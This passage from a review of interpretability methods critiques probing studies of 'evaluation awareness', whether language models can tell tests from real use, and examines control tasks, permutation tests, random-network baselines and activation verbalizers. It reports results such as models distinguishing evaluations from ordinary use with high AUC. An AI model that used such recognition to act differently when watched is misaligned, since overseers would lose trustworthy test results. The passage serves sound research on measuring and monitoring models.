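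Noël's design reproduces both a rising and a falling trend, and both published correlations lie within its range. Noël seems to go too far in attributing the disagreement to the contrast prompts. Both studies took their contrast questions from Nguyen and colleagues, so the wording of the questions can't explain why the results differ. The studies tested different models and may have formatted the prompts differently. Formatting can greatly affect results. Chaudhary and colleagues, for example, got much higher scores for one model with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

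Noël also designed the framings rather than sampling prompts that researchers actually write. The spread among prompts in real use could be smaller.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

To analyse the scores, Noël used generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements that depend on the examiner's choices. It divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources. Here is a small invented example with two models and two framings:

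| | Framing A | Framing B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Large model | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Each model's average is 0.01 from the overall average of 0.68, and each framing's average is 0.03 from it. Adding these effects predicts 0.64 for the small model with framing A (0.68 − 0.01 − 0.03). The actual score is 0.60, which is 0.04 lower. The other three scores are also 0.04 above or below their predictions. These differences are the interaction between model and framing.

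Squaring the three effects gives 0.0001 for the model, 0.0009 for the framing and 0.0016 for the interaction. The total variance is therefore 0.0026, of which the model accounts for about 4% and the interaction for more than 60%. A framing that raised every model's score equally wouldn't affect comparisons between them, but the interaction changes which model scores best.

In Noël's Qwen2.5 design, which also varied the test prompts, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. A model that scored high with one framing often scored low with another, so averaging over framings removed most of the differences between models. The four models' averages spanned only 0.023, compared with 0.102 for their published scores.

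The theory also predicts how far more data would help. Let *M* be the variance between models, *F* the variance from the interaction of model and framing, *I* the variance from the interaction of model and test items, and *R* the remainder. With *k* framings and *n* blocks of test items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn)).

A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores reflect only real differences between models. Suppose M = 1, F = 16, I = 1 and R = 2. One framing and one block of items give a reliability of 1/20, or 0.05. Unlimited items raise this only to 1/17, because every item is still scored with the same framing. Unlimited framings with one block of items raise it to 1/2.

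Noël's estimates follow this pattern. Reliability was 0.018 with one framing. It would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited test items, but to 0.54 with unlimited framings. The conventional minimum is 0.80. Noël calculates that about nine framings would be enough to reach it if models differed as much as their published scores suggest, and that the OLMo-2 models would need ten, based on their measured differences.

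The 0.8% figure comes from four small models and shouldn't be applied to others. The model's share was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, whose largest model has 32 billion parameters. But in all three families, the interaction between model and framing had a larger share than the model alone.

### A direction with no content

The test prompts make high scores easy to get. In the part of the Situational Awareness Dataset that these studies use, the test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the other prompts are real user requests. Noël found that a classifier that only counted words could separate the two kinds with an AUC of 0.993, so almost any direction that responds to a prompt's format will do fairly well.

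Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from casual requests, then tested it on ordinary requests rewritten in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. This fell to 7.2% when the training data included evaluations and ordinary requests in both formats. The improved probe may have learned to recognise evaluation, but it may also have learned which source each prompt came from, since the casual evaluation prompts came from a separate dataset.

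Nguyen and colleagues compared their probe with simple baselines. The probe had an AUC of 0.816, while prompt length gave 0.584 and random directions gave 0.517. But they tested the random directions only at the probe's layer, which they had chosen as the best of 80. A fair control would also test random directions at all 80 layers and report the best result.

Noël built one from the contrast questions that Manek had released. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the activations for the two answers to question *i*, the usual direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. Noël multiplied each difference by a random *sᵢ*, either 1 or −1:

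d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ).

Random signs reverse which answer counts as "evaluation" for about half of the questions, so the direction no longer has a consistent meaning. The prompts, processing and search over layers stay the same. This method adapts control tasks, in which researchers train probes on arbitrary labels.

These content-free directions reached between 70% and 116% of Manek's published scores for four Qwen2.5 models. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, while the content-free average was 0.203 or 0.220, depending on how Noël formatted the prompts. Manek's released code includes both formats but doesn't record which one produced the published results. No model's score clearly exceeded its control in both formats.

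A similar control casts doubt on even the best of the ten probes in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. The researchers ran the same search over layers for 12 neutral directions. They took the 95th percentile of those directions' AUCs on each benchmark, and the median across benchmarks was 0.692. The best probe's AUC was 0.661, which is within the range that neutral directions could reach.

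### Choosing the layer and token

A researcher who tests every layer has many chances to find a good result, and AUCs can vary sharply between neighbouring layers. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.62, 0.44, 0.75, 0.44 and 0.72 for five consecutive layers of a Gemma 3 model. It would be strange for a model to represent evaluation only at every other layer, so the peak of 0.75 may be partly due to chance.

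The choice of token can matter just as much. The probe that scored 0.931 on hard reasoning problems was the direction from the 16 contrast pairs, read just before the model started reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports an AUC of only 0.427 at the start of the reasoning, with the layer chosen separately for each position.

Researchers can average activations over all tokens (mean pooling) instead of reading them at one token. Manek built directions from the answer token but scored test prompts by averaging over their tokens, and notes that a higher score therefore doesn't reliably mean "more like an evaluation".

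Published descriptions often leave out such details. Noël tried 12 ways of processing the data, all consistent with the same published description, and the differences between them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single source. In one case, a change in the invisible characters that mark line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

### Paying for the search

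Suppose a useless probe has a 5% chance of looking significant at any one layer. If a model has 29 layers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or about 77%. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the real figure is lower. If the 29 layers amounted to only four independent tests, the chance would be about 19%.

**Nested cross-validation** scores a probe on data that was not used to choose its layer. The researcher splits the data into five parts and sets one aside. She trains a probe at every layer on three of the other four parts, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until each of the four has been the test part. She picks the layer with the best average test score, retrains its probe on all four parts, and scores it on the part she set aside. She then repeats this process with each of the other parts set aside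 and averages the five scores.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses this method to choose how strongly to penalise large weights. Its probes had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so they could fit their training data perfectly even if the inputs had no real relationship to the labels.

Picking the best-scoring layer sometimes inflates accuracy only slightly. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that the best of 12 layers scored only 0.001 to 0.019 higher in accuracy than a layer chosen on separate data. This choice matters more when the signal is weak, because luck then makes up more of the best score.

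**A permutation test** measures how well the same search does when there is nothing to find. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies it to pairs of true and false statements. The researchers randomly swapped the labels within pairs, reran the entire analysis, including the search over 29 layers, and recorded the best AUC. They did this 200 times and calculated

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that matched or beat the real result) / (200 + 1).

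No shuffled run matched the real result, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005. If nine had matched it, p would have been about 0.05. Each shuffled run also used its best layer, so the test accounts for the advantage of choosing the best layer for the real result.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a model represents demographic identity, applied the same random changes to all 32 layers at once to preserve the similarities between them. It also corrected for related data points. Without these two steps, the researchers would have attributed effects to the wrong places in the model three times.

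Neither method catches cues in the test material, so a probe that only detected multiple-choice questions could still pass both.

### The scaling studies after correction

Noël estimated how much of the scores reported by Chaudhary and colleagues came from searching over layers. Subtracting this lowered the correlation between score and model size from 0.60 to 0.56, so the search doesn't explain the trend. Noël didn't test the group's results against content-free directions, which would have required running all 15 models.

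Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of their main analysis because its scores didn't follow the expected pattern. They suggested that Qwen models had seen benchmark material in training. If that were the reason, small Qwen models should score unusually high with any framing. In Noël's design, the small models outscored the larger ones with 18 of the 36 pairs.

Manek also found that the best layer was near the end of small models and near the beginning of large ones. In Qwen2.5, it was 97% of the way through the 3-billion-parameter model and 3% of the way through the largest. But when Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer typically varied over a range spanning 26% of a model's layers, and in one case 83%. Many layers did almost equally well, so small changes in the data could change which one ranked first. The trend may be real, but this method can't establish it.

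Noël contacted both groups about two released data files in which the layers and test items seem to be swapped. Whether a published trend is positive or negative depends on which arrangement is correct. Neither group appears to have published a reply. Singh and Chaudhary's paper repeats the claim that evaluation awareness grows predictably with model size and uses the same contrast questions. It doesn't discuss Noël's findings, perhaps because it came out only a month after Noël's paper.

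Models may still be good at recognising tests, even though this way of measuring evaluation awareness has problems. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked models directly, choosing the most effective questions for each model on one set of data and using them on another to calculate the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 distinguished evaluations from ordinary use with an AUC of 0.91, and GPT-5.1 with an AUC of 0.82. But asking about tests may make a model consider the possibility, so these scores don't show how often it would have noticed a test without being asked.

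## How much of the answer a trained probe supplies

Even with good test sentences and a sensible choice of layer, a probe may compute the answer itself. Suppose a model's activations merely preserve two numbers from its prompt, and a researcher trains a large probe to predict whether their sum is even. With enough examples, the probe can learn the rule. Its success shows that the activations contain the two numbers, but not that the model added them.

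### Processing cannot add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used information theory to show why finding information in activations can't settle the matter. The theory measures uncertainty about a label *T* in bits, written H(T). If half the sentences in a test set are true, H(T) is 1 bit. H(T | S) is the average uncertainty left after seeing the sentence *S*, and the information that *S* gives about *T* is the reduction:

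I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S).

The model computes its activations *R* from the sentence by a fixed procedure. Someone who has *S* could therefore work out *R*, and seeing *R* as well would tell them nothing new. Extra evidence can't increase uncertainty on average, so

H(T | S) = H(T | S, R) ≤ H(T | R).

Subtracting both ends from H(T) gives I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R), the data-processing inequality. If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is very likely when the activations are lists of a thousand or more numbers, *R* also determines *S*. The same reasoning then gives I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S), so the two are equal.

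The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, even if the model has only copied the words and hasn't worked out whether Oslo is in Norway.

A probe's average error, measured in bits, can't fall below H(T | R), so a more accurate probe always gives a closer estimate of the information present. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommended using the most accurate probe available, however complex. They saw no difference between a probe that finds grammar in activations and one that learns the grammar itself.

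Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that activations can contain information that is hard for a probe to extract. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of BERT, an early language model. For comparison, they used fastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. The word can be recovered from BERT's activations, so in theory they contain at least as much information as fastText's numbers. Yet in six of eleven languages the probes did slightly worse with BERT. In Turkish, they left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The probes couldn't learn to extract all the information in BERT's activations from a limited number of examples. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should find a rigorous way to measure how easy a property is to extract.

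### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had already proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorising. They also studied parts of speech, using an older language model called ELMo and a set of 45 tags. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a random tag for every word in the vocabulary. "Cat" might get the tag for verbs, and "ran" the tag for adjectives.
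2. Label every occurrence of a word with its random tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy on the random tags from its accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

A probe can't use grammar to predict the random tags. It has to identify each word from its activation and memorize that word's tag. Most words in the new sentences also appear in the training sentences, so a probe that can memorize enough tags can still score well.

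| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Its success on the real tags might therefore depend a lot on memorising which tag each word usually takes. Shrinking the network to 10 hidden units lowers its accuracy by almost nothing on the real tags but by 12.2 points on the random ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity at the time, but it didn't reliably improve selectivity.

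Selectivity also depends on the activations. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer got 96.6% of the real tags right, slightly fewer than on the first layer, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on grammar there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy, so it appeared to be the least selective probe in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task, since activations that make every word easy to identify would also contribute.

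Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising is part of knowing a language, since a learner can't work out from a general rule that "cat" is a noun. This is a good reason not to pick whichever probe has the highest selectivity, but selectivity is still worth reporting because readers need to know what the probe could have memorised.

A more serious limitation is that a probe can have high selectivity without detecting the property it was trained to predict. If every false sentence contains "not" and no true one does, a probe that detects only that word gets 100% accuracy on the real labels and about 50% on random ones, so its selectivity is as high as possible.

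Control tasks also measure how well a probe can memorise rather than how well it can compute. In the earlier example, two numbers in the activations have the same sign exactly when a sentence is true. A probe that multiplies them and applies a single weight has almost no room to memorise, so it would fail a control task and be highly selective, even though it does all the multiplying. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Both examples show that this claim is too strong.

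### Shuffled labels in recent studies

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, used control tasks to study how models represent other people's beliefs. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions of the story but not in others. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained linear probes on 12 models to predict whether the statement is true and whether Noor would think so.

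Some of these probes had thousands of adjustable weights, so Bortoletto and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. Those probes performed at chance, and the researchers concluded that the original probes weren't exploiting spurious patterns.

Chance performance on shuffled labels isn't evidence that a probe is weak. Hewitt and Liang gave a word the same random tag every time it appeared, so a probe that memorised the tags could use them on new sentences. But when researchers shuffle labels across separate stories, nothing learned from one story helps with the next. Any probe, however powerful, should then get about 50% on new stories, even if it memorised every training label.

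In their second, more informative control, they kept only the few directions along which the activations varied most, so the probe had far fewer weights. For the Llama-2 models, these smaller probes preserved most of the original accuracy.

The wording of the stories can also affect a probe's accuracy. A probe on Pythia-70M, a tiny model, was 95% accurate at classifying the statement as true or false. In Noor's story, almond milk is both the last milk mentioned and the milk in the pitcher. If other stories follow the same pattern, a probe could do well by matching the statement to the last item mentioned, and neither control would detect this.

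Noor's belief is harder to read from such cues because it depends on both whether she saw the swap and which milk the statement names. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe can't succeed by adding up those two facts, just as it couldn't with the four sentences about Paris. In that case, a probe that does well must be using something the model has already combined. Accuracy was about 80% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and about 60% for a Pythia model of similar size. So although the Llama score is lower than the 95%, it is better evidence that the model contributed to the answer. The result was also fragile, since adding ten random tokens before the statement generally reduced accuracy.

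*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks more carefully. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work. Transplants from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. In one control, all activations from the same position get the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. In another, the researchers shuffle the real labels among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control in all 50 cases, so position can't explain all of their success. The average AUC difference was 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

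### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs only a few examples to find the pattern and the other needs a huge number. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that accounts for this effort. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. An even guess between two labels takes 1 bit, while a correct prediction with *p* = 0.9 takes about 0.15 bits.

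Alice and Bob start with no trained probe, so Alice sends the first few labels without compression. They both train the same probe on those labels, then Alice uses it to encode the next batch and Bob uses it to decode that batch. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has every label.

Suppose there are 100 true-or-false labels, and the first 10 take 10 bits to send. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 90 take about 14 bits, for a total of 24. If it instead gives the correct label a probability of only 0.6 for the next 40 and 0.9 for the last 50, the total is 47 bits, although the probe ends up just as accurate. Voita and Titov call this method the online code. In their other version, the variational code, the message includes the probe itself as well as the labels, so a complicated probe takes more bits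 to send than a simple one.

On ELMo's lowest layer, the real tags took 173 kilobits to send with the online code and the random tags took 302, even though a large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. The researchers repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had a shorter description length in all ten.

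The variational code also removed parts of the probe that took more bits to describe than they saved, so researchers who use this method don't have to pick a probe size by hand. On the next layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, compared with 272 and 260 for random tags.

A short description shows that the labels are easy to learn from the activations, but the probe might still be learning a cue. A probe that only has to detect the word "not" would need very few examples and would give a very short description.

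### Usable information

The data-processing argument assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from it. Decrypting the message adds no information in the sense the data-processing argument uses, but it makes the information usable.

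To define this, they choose a family *V* of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. H_V(T | R) is the average cost in bits, −log₂ p, that the best predictor in the family achieves when it sees *R*, and H_V(T) is the lowest cost without seeing it. The usable information is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If *V* contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary information. Restricting *V* to linear probes changes the result for the activations whose two numbers have the same sign when a sentence is true. A linear probe can do no better than give every sentence a probability of 0.5, so the usable information is 0 bits. If a later layer multiplies the two numbers, the usable information rises to 1 bit, although ordinary information is 1 bit at both layers. The increase comes from the model's processing, which is what researchers want to measure.

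In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues use this idea to answer Pimentel and colleagues. If someone gave every sentence a unique number, that number would contain as much ordinary information about grammar as BERT's activations, but BERT's activations would be much more useful. They conclude that probing was never meant to estimate ordinary information. Researchers still use the newer definition, for instance to compare networks in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026).

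The usual way to compare activations with a baseline is to train a probe on each and subtract the baseline's score. Hewitt and colleagues also improved this method. Suppose 100 words each take one of two tags. The word itself determines the tag for 90 of them, and the other 10 depend on context. A probe that sees only the word gets those 90 right and half of the other 10 by guessing, for a score of 95. Suppose also that a layer records the tags of only the 10 ambiguous words. A probe on that layer gets those 10 right and half of the other 90 by guessing, for a score of 55. Subtracting the baseline's 95 gives −40, which makes the layer look useless even though it records the tags that the baseline probe had to guess.

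Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline and the layer together, and another on the baseline alone. In this example they score 100 and 95, so the layer adds 5 points.

With real activations, the choice of method affected how the layers compared. The usual subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for its second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent drop from the first layer to the second was therefore in information that the word alone already supplied. In RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, the part-of-speech information that depends on context also lasted into much deeper layers than researchers had thought.

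Conditional probing would suit the logic problems on which a probe did fairly well even without the premises. A probe given the activations both with and without the premises could show what the premises add beyond the conclusion's plausibility. But the baseline has to include the right cue, because conditional probing attributes to the model anything the baseline leaves out.

### Networks with random weights

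Researchers can also run the same probe on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and so found some that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The 2025 paper similarly reports that a simple probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative.

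A probe can score above chance on a random network because the network scrambles the text but largely preserves its information, and some words are more common in positive reviews. The paper therefore recommends testing a probe's score on the trained network against its scores on randomised networks, as well as against chance. If the probe scores higher on the trained network than on all of 20 random versions, the *p*-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

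Probes on an untrained network can score almost as well as probes on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to design molecules. Linear probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and for every property the two scores were within 0.036 of each other. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so it had learned something that these probes didn't detect.

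Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into thousands of features without labels. A language model describes each feature, and the description gets a score for how well it predicts where the feature is active. In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, these scores were often similar for trained and random weights. But features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, even in late layers, while features from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

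Some methods clearly distinguish trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for meaningful features in individual positions of an activation. The average score was 0.801 for a trained Qwen model and 0.608 for a random version, with similar gaps for Gemma and Mistral models. None of the 175 candidate features reached the threshold of 0.75 in the random Qwen or Gemma model, and only 11 did in the random Mistral model.

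Comparisons with a random network depend on which weights the researchers randomise. Voita and Titov randomised only the layers above ELMo's trained word representations, so their "random" network still contained a lot of learned information about individual words. Sending the part-of-speech labels took 462 kilobits using the word representations alone, 294 using the random layers and 192 using the trained ones. The random layers, which mix information from each word with information from its neighbours, therefore achieved about 60% of the saving that the trained layers did. Heap and colleagues also randomised the word representations in some of their networks, which removes this advantage.

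For truth probes, a random network is an easy baseline to beat. It has learned no geography, so its activations shouldn't help a probe much in judging whether Oslo is in Norway. Beating this baseline doesn't show that a trained model's activations track truth, because the model would also beat it if they tracked plausibility or how often people repeat a claim. The baseline can still expose simpler cues, such as the word "not" or sentence length, because a random network's activations preserve them.

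### The dispute over linear probes

Many researchers think a model represents a property only if a simple probe can read it from the activations. They argue that a linear probe can compute little by itself, so the model must have done most of the computation. They also argue that later parts of the model could easily use a property stored in such a simple form.

Others reply that a model need not store its knowledge linearly. Hewitt and Liang found some support for this when they trained probes to predict which word in a sentence another word depends on. Even after they tuned the probes for selectivity, the best neural network probe got 92.8% right, compared with 91.0% for the best simple probe.

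*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a much larger gap between probes. The researchers predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions from activations during its reasoning. A linear probe got 31.85% right, while an attention probe, which combines activations from many tokens, got 87.98%. With random labels, the attention probe got 28.24%. This is strong evidence against relying on a linear probe at a single token. But because the attention probe had more activations to work with, the comparison doesn't show that the information at any one token was encoded nonlinearly.

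Sometimes a more flexible probe finds little or nothing that a linear probe missed. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studied models trained on formal tasks such as matching brackets. When a linear probe scored 0.961, a small neural network probe scored 0.969. In a differently trained model, the linear probe scored only 0.560 and the neural network probe scored 0.525, which makes it less likely that the linear probe had missed something there.

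The argument for linear probes is strongest at the model's last layer. The model computes its token scores from the final activation much as a linear probe would, so anything that affects the next word has to be easy to read there. The argument is weaker at earlier layers because the layers that follow are nonlinear and could use information that no linear probe can find. A linear probe's failure at an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information.

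A linear probe's success doesn't show that the model knows something either. The probes for drug-likeness were linear and worked almost as well on an untrained network. A model may store knowledge in complicated ways, as the other side argues, but a flexible probe's success doesn't show that it does, because the probe may have computed the answer itself. This problem is much worse when the decoder is a language model, and unrestricted decoders can make even some causal tests trivially easy to pass.

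Hewitt and colleagues suggest treating the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how the model stores a property. That seems better than trying to find one correct kind of probe. Researchers can then run both simple and flexible probes on the trained model and on a baseline. Hewitt and Liang's results allow such a comparison, using ELMo's first layer and an untrained network that kept ELMo's word representations:

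| Task and probe | Trained | Untrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2% | 96.3% | 0.9 |
| Parts of speech, neural network | 97.3% | 97.1% | 0.2 |
| Dependencies between words, simple | 89.7% | 79.9% | 9.8 |
| Dependencies between words, neural network | 92.5% | 86.5% | 6.0 |

For parts of speech, the trained layer's advantage almost disappears with the larger probe, which can learn nearly all of the task from the untrained network. For dependencies, the larger probe only narrows the gap to six points, so training must have given ELMo some information about sentence structure that this probe couldn't easily learn on its own.

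## Decoders that are themselves language models

With a verbalizer, researchers don't have to train a separate probe for every property. But because a verbalizer is itself a language model, it may answer from what it learned in training. Suppose it answers "Norway" when given activations from a sentence about Oslo. It may have found the country in the activations, or it may have found only the word "Oslo" and supplied the country from its training.

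### Putting activations into a prompt

Researchers give the verbalizer a prompt with one or more placeholder tokens and insert the target model's activations at those positions. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, does this without training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. For example, a researcher runs the target on a text that ends in "Paris" and copies the last token's activation from one layer. She then gives the verbalizer a prompt such as "The name of the city is x" and replaces its activation for "x" with the copied one. The verbalizer continues the prompt, ideally with "Paris".

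*LatentQA* trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the target's activations. The training data include conversations in which the target was told to do something, such as talk like a pirate. The verbalizer gets a question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", along with activations from the conversation. Researchers can work out the right answer from the instruction, so they don't need to know beforehand how the target represents it.

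Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive, and a task in which the verbalizer predicts up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. They call the result an activation oracle. Its prompt gives the layer number, a row of placeholders and a question. At each placeholder, the oracle's own activation *h* becomes

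h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where *v* is the target's activation and ‖h‖ is the length of *h*. If h = (3, 4), its length is 5. If v = (0, 200), only its direction, (0, 1), matters. Stretching that direction to length 5 and adding it gives (3, 9). The rescaling keeps an unusually large activation from swamping the oracle's own.

### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA and activation oracles can learn only from examples whose answers somebody can work out. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that avoids this, the natural language autoencoder. It trains two language models together, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a description *z*. The reconstructor receives only *z* and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction as small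 as possible:

L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²],

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with smaller errors more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns to predict activations from these descriptions.

The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If the autoencoder's loss is 0.15 and guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5, the share is 0.7.

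The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point and gave both models a warm start. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that stopped at a random point and summarised what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The autoencoders usually explained 30% to 40% of the variance after the warm start alone, and 60% to 80% once training was finished.

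Opus was given only the text, so its summaries were guesses about what another model might represent. The verbalizer learned to make similar guesses before reconstruction training began.

### Answering from the text alone

The first check is whether a verbalizer needs the activations at all. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, that earlier studies had used to evaluate verbalizers. It compared Patchscopes and a LatentQA verbalizer with an ordinary copy of the same model that saw the original text and the question, but no activations.

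| Model | Text only | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

These are average accuracies. Patchscopes did worst even though its scoring was lenient. It produced one answer for each layer at which the researchers inserted the activation, and they counted the method as correct if any of those answers was right.

A verbalizer isn't given the original text but may be able to recover it from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations. Given the activations of every token, this model recovered the text with high fidelity. They then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the same six kinds of question. Its accuracy again averaged 0.64. A single token's activation preserved less of the text, and questions about athletes'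 sports and positions became much harder to answer.

So a verbalizer could do well on these questions by recovering the text and then answering from its own knowledge. The results show only that we can't tell from high scores on such questions whether it does this.

### When only one model knows the answer

Researchers can tell where an answer comes from only if the target and the verbalizer know different things. If both know that Oslo is in Norway, either could have supplied the country. If only the target knows a fact, and neither the text nor the question reveals it, the verbalizer can do better than chance only by reading the target's activations. If only the verbalizer knows it, a correct answer must come from the verbalizer. A mismatch of knowledge is the decisive control because it can show which model supplied the fact, while a text-only comparison can show that the activations weren't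 necessary.

Li and colleagues created mismatches with PersonaQA, a collection of biographies of invented people. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The researchers trained the target on the biographies and gave the verbalizer activations from prompts about these people.

In the first version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the names. The LatentQA verbalizer got 72% of the countries right, although it had never read the biographies. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When the verbalizers were given activations from a target model that had learned the shuffled facts, their answers fitted the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. This resembles the test of facilitated communication in which the facilitator and the client saw different pictures, because the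 two models had different answers to the same question and the verbalizer tended to give its own.

In the last version, the names and the facts were both made up, so a verbalizer couldn't guess the facts from stereotypes. The researchers also trained a verbalizer on such facts and paired it with one target that knew them and one that didn't. The percentages below are averages over the six kinds of fact.

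| Who had learned the facts | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0% | 0% |
| Both models | 24% | 35% |
| Only the verbalizer | 27% | 37% |

Once the verbalizer had learned the facts, its accuracy did not depend on whether the target knew them. If the verbalizer had been reading the target's knowledge, its accuracy should have fallen when the target lacked that knowledge.

Some of the 27% may not come from knowing particular people. The verbalizer's training dataset had at most ten possible answers for each kind of fact, so a verbalizer that had learned only those answers would be right about one time in ten or more. Patchscopes also got many tries at each question, but neither advantage depends on the target.

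The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret. The verbalizer had never seen the invented answers, so it would have had to spell out unfamiliar words from an activation. The target may also not have recalled a person's favourite food on reading their name, since facts can be stored in a model's weights without appearing in its activations for a particular prompt. A linear probe on the target's activations averaged only about 25% on the enlarged dataset, which suggests that the activations held little for a verbalizer to find.

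### Secrets that a verbalizer can recover

Activation oracles have since done better on this kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of PersonaQA with 100 invented people and real foods, sports and countries, shuffled to break the stereotypes. They trained the target models on the biographies, but trained the oracles only on activations from the models before that training. They then gave a target the text "My name is" followed by an invented person's name, and the oracle answered questions about that person from the target's activations.

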